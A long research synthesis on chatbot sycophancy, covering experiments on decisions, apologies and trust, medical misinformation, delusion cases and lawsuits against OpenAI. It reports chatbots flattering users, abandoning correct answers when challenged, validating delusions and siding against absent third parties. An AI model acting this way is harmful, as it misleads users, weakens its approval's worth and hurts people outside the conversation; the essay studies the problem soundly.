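If an AI's agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, chatting with it should widen the gap between people who started out leaning opposite ways. The table shows this gap in standard deviations of the choices people made alone.

| Before the final decision | Chatbot arguments supporting the user's leaning | Gap between people who leaned opposite ways |
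|---|---|---|
| No conversation | None given | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap, even though it mostly argued for whatever the user already favoured. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. There was weak evidence of widening on only one of the thirty decisions, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and one such result in thirty could easily be chance. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

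An argument isn't always new evidence, which probably explains why this seems to contradict the arithmetic about the spiteful manager, in which 64% support was enough to make the woman almost certain. Someone who is inclined to send most of her $3 to a stranger has already thought of reasons to be generous, and hearing them again adds little. But if she hasn't considered that the money might get lost on the way, one mention of it may change her mind. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this explanation, and also that people may discount agreement from a chatbot they know to be agreeable. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the confirming chatbot never showed people anything that conflicted with their guess.

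The data support this view. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people's choices moved, followed by agreement and then flattery. A chatbot can apparently be quite warm without misleading people, as long as it mentions what they have missed.

The more sycophantic chatbot had almost none of the ordinary one's moderating effect, but it didn't make people more extreme than they would have been alone. It also seems to have reduced errors less than the ordinary one did while making people more certain of their answers, although the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. For someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, the relevant comparison is with no conversation, and even the sycophantic version did no measurable harm compared with that. But a company deciding on an update is choosing between two chatbots, and replacing the ordinary one with the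 more sycophantic one would have taken away most of the benefit to users.

Jiang and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic answers significantly shift the choices people make with AI help. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's results, in which two chatbots also led to different choices. But a shift is harmful only if the new choice is worse, and for many decisions nobody can say which choice was right.

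Satisfaction metrics would have slightly favoured the better, less sycophantic chatbot in this experiment. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. This counts against the premise that users reward sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may like the amount of validation current chatbots give but don't want more.

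The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study differed a lot from the one about the resignation letter. People have little pride at stake in a tax calculation, and the default opening message described their leaning neutrally, without any grievance. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity or ego. Their results make it hard to claim that sycophantic advice generally leads to worse decisions, but they don't settle how it affects the decisions of a furious employee late at night.

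### Do newer models behave the same way?

The newest model in these experiments on people is GPT-5.2, and some experiments used the older GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. To see whether their chatbots were typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the modified one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

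Jiang and colleagues found more encouraging results. Models with higher scores on a public leaderboard reversed their verdicts less often when a user disagreed. Both findings can be true, because a model can stick to its verdict while mostly giving reasons that suit the user. As models improve, the remaining sycophantic reversals may also become harder to spot. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise these reversals from the text of an answer alone, but it did little better than guessing on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models they tested.

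### From advice to loss

People do act on what chatbots tell them, at least by their own account. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, with 2,302 participants representative of the British population. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The trial found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

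This is strong evidence that advice leads to action, but weak evidence about sycophancy, because the trial compared personal advice with small talk rather than flattering advice with candid advice. Participants could also have counted as following advice if they did something trivial or already planned. The well-being result is an average, so some people's lives could have improved while others came to regret what they did. Still, a trial of this size would have had a fair chance of detecting serious harm from typical GPT-4o advice.

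People don't follow advice blindly. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), which *Tailored to you* (2026) describes, few people adopted moral advice from an AI when the AI justified it badly. This caution may not protect users much against sycophancy, because a flattering answer often gives them reasons they already find convincing.

Acting on a false medical answer could do obvious damage, but the studies so far examine what models write, not whether people act on it. According to Jiang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic models produce more false medical information when they defer to users. Batista and Griffiths report that when Fanous and colleagues (2025) tested models on medical and mathematical questions, the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Models may change their verdicts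 less often on health than on most everyday topics. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, they reversed their verdicts on health habits 13% of the time, compared with 32% for relationships.

Together with the British trial, these results suggest that some patients will follow false medical advice that a chatbot gave to agree with them. But that conclusion combines results from different people, models and questions, and someone who follows advice about sleep may still call a doctor before changing a prescription. None of this evidence shows how often patients have taken the wrong drug or put off treatment because a chatbot deferred to them.

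The most serious harms on record come from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and press reports link the most serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

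These cases include every step from validation to loss, but they can't show how much of the loss sycophancy caused. Nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm, or how many of those harmed would have become ill anyway. The experiments can't show this either, because their conversations lasted from a few minutes to twenty minutes, while Torres's beliefs developed over weeks.

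## Who else pays when an AI takes the user's side?

When Eugene Torres cut ties with his family, his relatives presumably suffered too, though none of them had asked the chatbot anything. Economists call harm to people outside an exchange an externality. Factory smoke, for example, harms neighbours who neither own the factory nor buy from it. Here the exchange is between a user, who gets an answer, and a company, which gets a rating and perhaps a subscription.

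A user's hindsight rating includes an externality only as far as she cares about the people affected. Write *u* for the effect of the advice on her, *t* for its effect on another person, and *α* for the weight she gives that person's welfare, where 1 means as much as her own and 0 means none. Even if she knows everything that happened, her hindsight rating reflects only

$$u + \alpha t$$

while the total effect on the two of them is *u* + *t*.

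Suppose a woman missed her sister's birthday dinner, and a chatbot tells her she has nothing to apologise for. Not apologising spares her an awkward phone call, a benefit of 2 to her, but hurts her sister by 5. If she gives her sister's welfare half the weight of her own (*α* = 0.5), she values the outcome at 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and regrets taking the advice. If the chatbot also persuades her that her sister is manipulative, and *α* drops to 0.2, she values the same outcome at 2 − 1 = +1 and is glad she took the advice. The total effect is 2 − 5 = −3 in both cases. A sycophantic answer can therefore harm someone and also make the user care less about that harm.

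The weight can even be negative, since someone who wants to hurt an ex-partner will rate a chatbot's help more highly if the ex-partner suffers. But injured people often retaliate. If the sister stops returning calls, the user bears part of the loss, and a rating given in hindsight may reflect that part.

Some of the people harmed are identifiable, such as the sister, a colleague, a partner, or a patient whose doctor asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken diagnosis. Researchers could interview them, and some of them complain or sue. Other harm is spread thinly across a group. In one test prompt used by Cheng and colleagues, a user is considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. The supervisor is identifiable, but much of the harm may fall on everyone who relies on that work, and few of them would find out. Almost all the evidence on sycophancy concerns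 identifiable people, and even that evidence is indirect.

### How often models side with the user

The fullest evidence comes from the final version of Cheng and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in March 2026, which includes an experiment that the 2025 preprint lacked. The researchers first tested eleven models (four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven that anyone can download and run). Another language model graded whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

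On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The human answers to general advice questions, which came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, affirmed the user 39% of the time. The researchers' charts label each model with its difference from that 39%, which suggests that the 49% is in percentage points and that the models affirmed users nearly nine times in ten.

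That rate leaves out answers that took no side. The median model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so it explicitly affirmed the user in about a quarter of all its answers. Most users who ask for advice apparently get suggestions without a judgement. Those answers may not be harmless, since a chatbot that helps someone carry out a plan without questioning it can seem to approve.

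The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had ruled against the poster, and the models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of them. This doesn't by itself prove favouritism, because a model answering at random would affirm the poster half the time, and every mistake in a sample chosen this way favours the poster. Forum votes can also be wrong, although the result held when the researchers used paid crowdworkers' judgements instead. The result is worrying for third parties because the posters seem to have treated them badly, and the models sided with the posters about half the time.

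A last set of 6,560 statements described potentially harmful actions, including deceiving people and damaging relationships. When the models gave an explicit verdict, they affirmed the action 47% of the time. These affirmations covered roughly a tenth of all the statements. Some of the actions would harm only the user. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the rates may be out of date for current chatbots.

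### Less willing to apologise

An affirming answer harms the other person only if it changes what the user does. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, and publicly recorded their main analyses beforehand so that they couldn't choose a more favorable one later.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Reddit readers had judged the poster wrong in each, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the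 difference that sycophantic replies made to these ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

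The percentages compare average ratings, so the 62% doesn't mean that 62% more people thought they were right. The effects were smaller when the conflict was real. The percentages imply that willingness to repair in the live chats averaged about 4.9 with the critical chatbot and 4.4 with the sycophantic one. Both are above the midpoint of the scale, so even the people the chatbot flattered were, on average, inclined to make up.

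Participants also wrote letters to the other person. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after a critical reply and in 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the researchers treated this measure as exploratory, and participants risked no embarrassment because nobody would receive the letters.

A company going by satisfaction metrics would have preferred the sycophantic replies. Participants rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. The same participants had become less willing to apologise, and the study did not collect ratings from the people waiting for those apologies.

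Warm and machine-like replies had about the same effect on people's judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI rather than a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling answers as AI-generated would therefore probably do little to help the other person in the quarrel.

A more likely explanation is that sycophantic replies less often mentioned the other person or considered that person's point of view. A user who thinks only about her own side has less reason to apologise. Many participants nonetheless described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment with human and AI labels, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

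### Flattery or the lack of criticism?

Because these experiments compared approval with disapproval, part of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. In symbols, with *F*, *N* and *C* for the average willingness to repair after a flattering, neutral and critical reply, the experiments measured

$$C - F = (C - N) + (N - F)$$

and only the last term is the harm that flattery does compared with saying nothing either way. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as tacit approval.

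*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports in a footnote on a later study that did use a neutral chatbot. In it, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the sycophantic group didn't blame the other person more than the neutral group did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The team also preregistered this study, and it included Cheng and Lee, who led the *Science* paper, so the result didn't come from a rival group looking for faults.

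The study was large enough for its null result on blame to be informative. The live-chat experiment found an effect on willingness to repair of about a quarter of a standard deviation, judging from its published margin of error. A study with 1,099 people split evenly between two chatbots would almost certainly detect an effect of that size. It would miss an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation more than half the time, so a small effect on blame remains possible.

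However, the null result covers blame and perspective-taking, so it doesn't directly contradict the other study's findings on feeling in the right and willingness to repair the relationship. For example, a man can feel fully justified in skipping a friend's wedding, and see no need to apologise, without thinking any worse of the friend.

The neutral chatbot may not have been entirely neutral in its effect. In their main studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o draft an answer, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. If people take such an answer as tacit approval, both groups in the comparison received some approval, and we would expect a small difference between them. A group that thought about the conflict without AI would have helped to settle this.

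Sycophantic and neutral AIs do seem to give different advice. In a separate three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. But researchers haven't shown that one such conversation makes users think worse of the other person.

This criticism applies least to the two imagined-dilemma experiments. Readers had judged the participant's character to be in the wrong, so disapproval was roughly what an honest adviser would have offered. These experiments support the claim that people who have behaved badly are less ready to put it right after being praised than after hearing the truth. The live-chat experiment is weaker evidence for this claim because nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. The critical chatbot must sometimes have pushed people to apologise when they had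 done nothing wrong.

On this evidence, the other person mainly loses an apology they would have received if the AI had been candid with the user. There is little sign that flattery makes people more hostile than they would otherwise have been. People outside the conversation will therefore probably gain if a company replaces a flattering model with one that tells users when they are wrong, but they may gain very little if the new model just avoids taking sides.

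Even the missing apology is an inference, because neither research team contacted the friends and relatives in these conflicts to ask whether they wanted an apology, whether they later got one, or how much its absence hurt. In some cases it is better not to apologize. For example, a woman whose partner blames her for his outbursts may need to hear that she did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues also steered participants towards fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing them, so the loss in each case was probably modest.

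Small losses could still add up, especially when both people in a quarrel consult a chatbot. Each is then a third party to the other's conversation. Suppose both are partly at fault and, like the letter-writers, each apologises with probability 0.75 after a critical reply and 0.5 after a sycophantic one. If they decide independently, the chance that neither apologises rises from 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. In real quarrels one apology often prompts another, so the true figures would differ. But sycophantic replies can still prevent both apologies, and each user might still give a thumbs-up.

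### Verdicts on people who aren't there

Records of real use suggest that when a chatbot encourages a doubtful belief, the belief is often about another person. Sharma and colleagues examined about 7,200 Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, ahead of future events, facts about the world, and the user's own identity or abilities.

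The same was true of the other risks in the study. In about 7,900 conversations where the AI might have replaced the user's value judgements with its own, the most common topic was the character or conduct of someone in the user's life. In about 13,200 where it might have led the user into actions that didn't fit their values, the most common topic was personal relationships. Claude called partners "narcissistic" or "toxic", divided blame between people by percentage, and praised planned confrontations as a "kill shot". Some users cited its descriptions to justify increasingly aggressive steps against neighbours, relatives and business opponents.

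In conversations like these, the chatbot has only one side of the story. An honest friend might know the sister, or at least ask what she would say. Neither the chatbot nor a researcher reading the transcript can tell whether a partner described as abusive really is. Some of these verdicts must have been right, and some may have helped people leave harmful relationships.

The study provides little evidence of how much other people were harmed. Among the users who adopted false beliefs, some sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspirators. The data contain only the accusers' descriptions of these people. Sharma and colleagues also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they held that an AI should not empower people to pursue harmful aims. This excluded many of the users most likely to hurt someone else.

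### Claims in court

Some people have sued a chatbot's maker, saying that one of the chatbot's users harmed them or a family member. Their claims are allegations, which the company can dispute and a court may reject. None of the reports on the cases below describes a finding that a chatbot caused the harm or that its maker must pay for it.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, hers in California state court and his in federal court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he wasn't crazy and validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. The complaint also acknowledges that he had struggled with alcohol after a divorce.

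OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because of the parallel case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm that caused Soelberg's suicide. He distinguished harm to a third party from harm to the user, even though both arose from the same conversations. Both suits can continue, and he did not decide who was responsible.

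Another suit was filed by someone who had tried to alert the company. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* describes an anonymous Californian whose former boyfriend used GPT-4o intensively for months. She alleges that it reinforced his delusions and helped him write clinical-looking reports portraying her as disturbed and dangerous, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. When she urged him to stop using ChatGPT and get professional help, he allegedly went back to the chatbot, which assured him that he was a "level 10 in sanity", according to NDTV's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Encouraged Stalker Ex-Boyfriend To Harass Her*. She also alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be sycophantic.

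If the woman's account is accurate, no satisfaction metric would have revealed a problem, because the man kept coming back and seems to have welcomed the answers. She instead filed an abuse report with OpenAI in November 2025. She says the company called the report serious and concerning and then sent her nothing more. In January 2026 the police arrested the man on charges that included bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, but the authorities deemed him unfit to stand trial. The suit, filed in 2026, seeks damages and safeguards against reinforcing delusions.

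The newest of these suits dates from November 2026. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on nine legal grounds. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing after a divorce, and then helped her plan to kill him. Allegedly, the chatbot first accepted one spouse's account of the other, which also happens in many of the milder conversations in the Claude data. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

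Lawsuits over mass shootings are more common but less relevant to sycophancy. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counts 37 suits over the February 2026 killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, seven filed in April and thirty in September. They mainly accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the police after its systems flagged the suspect's account eight months before the attack, though they also allege that OpenAI aided the attack. OpenAI disputes their version of how it decided not to alert the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) notes that Altman has apologised for not reporting the account.

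OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss these cases by 18 September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that a court in British Columbia would be a better place to hear the first seven. It has also lost a bid to keep the suspect's chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The logs might show whether the chatbot encouraged the suspect or merely answered her, which would help determine whether sycophancy played a part.

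Families and survivors of an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have brought similar claims. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiffs amended their suits, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss those as well, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026).

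Damages are a standard remedy for an externality because they make the company pay for harm it could otherwise ignore. If courts accept that OpenAI owes nothing to people outside the conversation, those people will bear the harm themselves. Even if plaintiffs won repeatedly, damages would cover only a small part of the problem. People sue over deaths, violence and months of stalking, where the loss is large and somebody has kept the chat logs. A sister who never got an apology has no legal claim, and she probably doesn't know that a chatbot advised against one.

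## What does repeated sycophantic advice do to trust?

If a chatbot tells nearly everyone that they owe no apology, its answer does little to help a woman work out whether she should apologise to her sister. So besides the harm that particular advice does, sycophancy makes an adviser's approval less informative, even for users who deserve it.

In the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the sycophantic model more than the critical one. Du and colleagues argue that sycophancy often erodes trust because it is insincere or exaggerated, but they base this on research into flattery between people and have no data of their own.

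Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. Reported trust is how much people say they trust an adviser, while deserved trust depends on how often the adviser's judgements are right. An adviser that approves bad plans as well as good ones deserves less trust, however much its users say they trust it.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that half of a user's plans are sound and that an adviser approves 90% of the sound ones. How much she learns from an approval depends on *q*, the share of unsound plans that the adviser approves too. By Bayes' rule,

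$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times q}$$

Without advice, a user might put the chance that her plan is sound at 50%. If a candid adviser approves 10% of unsound plans, its approval raises that chance to 90%. If a sycophantic adviser approves 51% of unsound plans, its approval raises the chance to only about 64%.

The 51% comes from the Reddit comparison, in which chatbots affirmed 51% of the posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The other figures are invented, and behaving badly in a quarrel is different from making an unsound plan. The example therefore illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't estimate how informative any real chatbot's approval is.

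| Adviser | Share of all plans it approves | Chance that an approved plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 50% | 90% |
| Sycophantic | 70.5% | 64% |
| Equally likely to be either | 60% | 75% |

In the last row, the user doesn't know which kind of adviser she has. One approval barely helps her find out, because both advisers approve most sound plans, possibly in identical words. The sycophantic adviser approves somewhat more often, so a user who first thought the two kinds equally likely should raise her suspicion of sycophancy only from 50% to about 59% after one approval.

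Until she knows more, she should treat any approval as a 75% chance that the plan is sound. That figure overstates how reliable the sycophantic adviser's approval is and understates the candid adviser's reliability by 15 points. Other chatbots' flattery therefore harms people who use a candid one, because it gives them reason to doubt approval they could safely have relied on. The same goes for a colleague or an investor who hears that "the AI liked the plan" and doesn't know which AI it was.

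The sycophantic adviser's criticism keeps more of its value than its praise does. When the sycophantic adviser objects to a plan, there is an 83% chance that the plan is unsound, compared with 90% for the candid adviser. But it objects to only about 30% of the user's plans, compared with 50% for the candid adviser.

With repeated use, she could try to detect sycophancy by counting approvals. Seven approvals in ten plans would favour the sycophantic explanation by odds of only about 2.3 to 1, but 35 in fifty would favour it by about 60 to 1. However, this works only if she knows that half of her plans are sound. If she believes that three-quarters are, she would expect a candid adviser to approve 70% of them, almost exactly the sycophantic adviser's rate. She would conclude that her adviser was candid and that an approved plan had a 96% chance of being sound, when the true figure was 64%.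 She would have to see how the plans turned out to discover the mistake.

### Trust without outcomes

People who can't check an adviser's answers often judge the adviser by how much the adviser agrees with them. This is sensible for someone who is usually right, because good advisers will usually agree with her and frequent disagreement suggests a bad one. The method fails if the adviser agrees with her whether or not she is right.

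*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment that varied advisers' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with participants. When participants didn't learn the right answers, their trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy. Accuracy did affect how far the advice changed their confidence, so they seem to have picked up some information about it that their ratings didn't reflect. When they learned the right answers, both accuracy and agreement affected their trust.

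Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that feedback matters just as much with chatbots. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, so that it was consistently right, consistently wrong or right half the time.

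Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Those who never saw the answers had no way of recognising bad advice. They followed the unhelpful adviser 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, but Jones and colleagues treat the two advisers as equally persuasive, so the gap probably doesn't mean that people preferred bad advice.

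Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start and cut back only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. In another experiment in the series, where everyone got feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

These advisers argued for assigned answers rather than simply agreeing with the user, so the experiments test bad advice in general, not sycophancy. Still, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. The results also suggest how a sycophantic chatbot could keep users' trust for a long time. A user quickly learns whether some of its advice is good, such as whether code runs or a recipe works. If the chatbot does well on those questions, she may trust it equally on her marriage, where feedback is slow and hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues saw a narrower version of this when participants who had received several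 rounds of correct advice also moved significantly towards the AI's answer when it argued for a false one.

A bad result doesn't always correct users' trust, because they can blame the wrong thing. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, one student blamed a poor performance with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another gave the candid chatbot a low reliability rating, despite its good advice, because it had contradicted a mistaken theory that the student still believed.

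### When users notice

The sharpest fall in trust comes from an early experiment with very obvious sycophancy. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) describes how 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a custom version instructed to agree with whatever they guessed. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of the 50 people used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

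Carro showed the correct answers to half of each group. Among people who had used the sycophantic version, reported trust fell significantly only in the half who saw the answers. This fits the idea that people need to see outcomes to adjust their trust, but each half had only about 25 people, too few to establish that the two halves really differed.

Some participants noticed the sycophancy without any answers to check. In the half that saw no answers, 16 people followed the sycophantic chatbot on all three questions. Their behaviour would have counted as complete trust, but 15 of them later said that its responses were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 blamed its habit of agreeing with them.

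The experiment is a poor guide to ordinary chatbots. Carro rejected 70 of 170 submissions, some because participants ignored instructions and some because the custom chatbot had given accurate answers instead of agreeing. These exclusions removed some of the less sycophantic conversations and may have made the two groups less comparable. Carro also acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, and many participants recognised its behaviour as abnormal. 38% said they would go on using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. They seem to have lost trust in the custom version, not in chatbots generally.

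Agreeing with users can make a chatbot seem more authentic if it doesn't also praise them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) asked 224 people to discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version either adopted the participant's opinion or stayed balanced, and either praised the participant or kept a neutral tone. When the chatbot kept a neutral tone, participants rated it more authentic if it adopted their opinion (4.09 on a seven-point scale) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). When it praised them, they rated it less authentic if it adopted their opinion (3.55) than if it stayed balanced (4.03).

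Sun and Wang's statistical analysis suggests that these impressions carried over to trust. The evidence isn't strong, because participants rated the praising versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81). Praise also made the chatbot seem more human, which tended to raise trust. The overall effect of praise plus agreement is therefore less clear than the authenticity scores suggest.

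If the pattern is real, though, a company could regain users' trust by making its chatbot gush less, without making it agree less often. In the worked example, the adviser would still approve 51% of unsound plans, and an approved plan would still have a 64% chance of being sound, but users would no longer see the gushing that might have made them suspicious.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each with an AI reply at one of five levels of validation, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell when the reply openly took the user's side and praised them. The fall was clearest in work conflicts. In conflicts within personal relationships, the most effusive replies even seemed warmer than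 those one level below, so people may tolerate more flattery on the subjects where it can do third parties the most harm.

A live experiment found no such fall. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, two had instructions to be more sycophantic, and one had instructions to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. In a separate test, simulated users repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions. The version that judged claims on their merits ended with the right answer 82% of the time, against 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

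Participants nonetheless trusted the most accurate version about half a point less than the ordinary model on a five-point scale, and trusted the sycophantic versions about as much as the ordinary one. They had no chance to see the difference in accuracy, because nobody can look up whether a four-day week is a good idea. They also rated the more accurate version as less respectful, so they may have trusted it less because of its manner rather than its willingness to disagree.

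These results conflict partly because the studies compared sycophancy with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared it with criticism, and sycophancy fared better. Yu and Rau included supportive but balanced replies, which fared better than sycophantic ones. Naveed and Fain found little difference between a sycophantic model and an ordinary one, but the ordinary model already agreed with users' stated opinions about 72 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model. A candid chatbot that is also kind might therefore lose less trust than the experiments with critical chatbots imply.

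Trust also depends on whether users notice the flattery. Along with the trust questions, Yu and Rau's respondents rated statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective", which must have drawn their attention to the problem. In ordinary use, people have to spot it themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found complaints about trust in about 1.3% of the user discussions of ChatGPT that it examined. Much as in the Bayesian example, these users reasoned that the chatbot's approval means nothing if it approves of everything. The figure doesn't measure how many users distrust ChatGPT, because people who never noticed the problem had nothing to complain about.

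### Less trust, similar influence

People can lose trust in a sycophantic chatbot and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label above the chat, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

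The simple AI label made no detectable difference. The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust, and made participants slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. But the warnings had no significant effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

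The warnings may still have helped a little. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. For feeling in the right, the margins of error for both explicit warnings extend to about 0.2, so the study can't rule out a benefit of 0.15. But it does show that people can report less trust while still seeing a conflict much as the chatbot presented it.

One possible reason is that the warnings left participants feeling just as understood and validated as before. People may also believe that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they have been flattered themselves. Chandra and colleagues point to more extreme examples. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were being sycophantic, but continued in their delusions.

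A company that tracks trust ratings could easily misread results like these. If ratings fell after it added a warning, it might conclude that users had become more careful, when they only thought less of the product.

### Three weeks of advice

Each of these experiments lasted a single session, but people who confide in a chatbot may do so for months. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. In the trial, they assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it on personal topics. The researchers chose topics that involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

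| Outcome over the three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Gap between willingness to seek advice from AI and from close friends and family | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

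*d* is the difference in standard deviations. On the first measure, repeated flattery made people more inclined to confide in the chatbot. This effect appeared early and showed no sign of fading over the three weeks. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot also felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory between conversations. They reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice than the other groups did.

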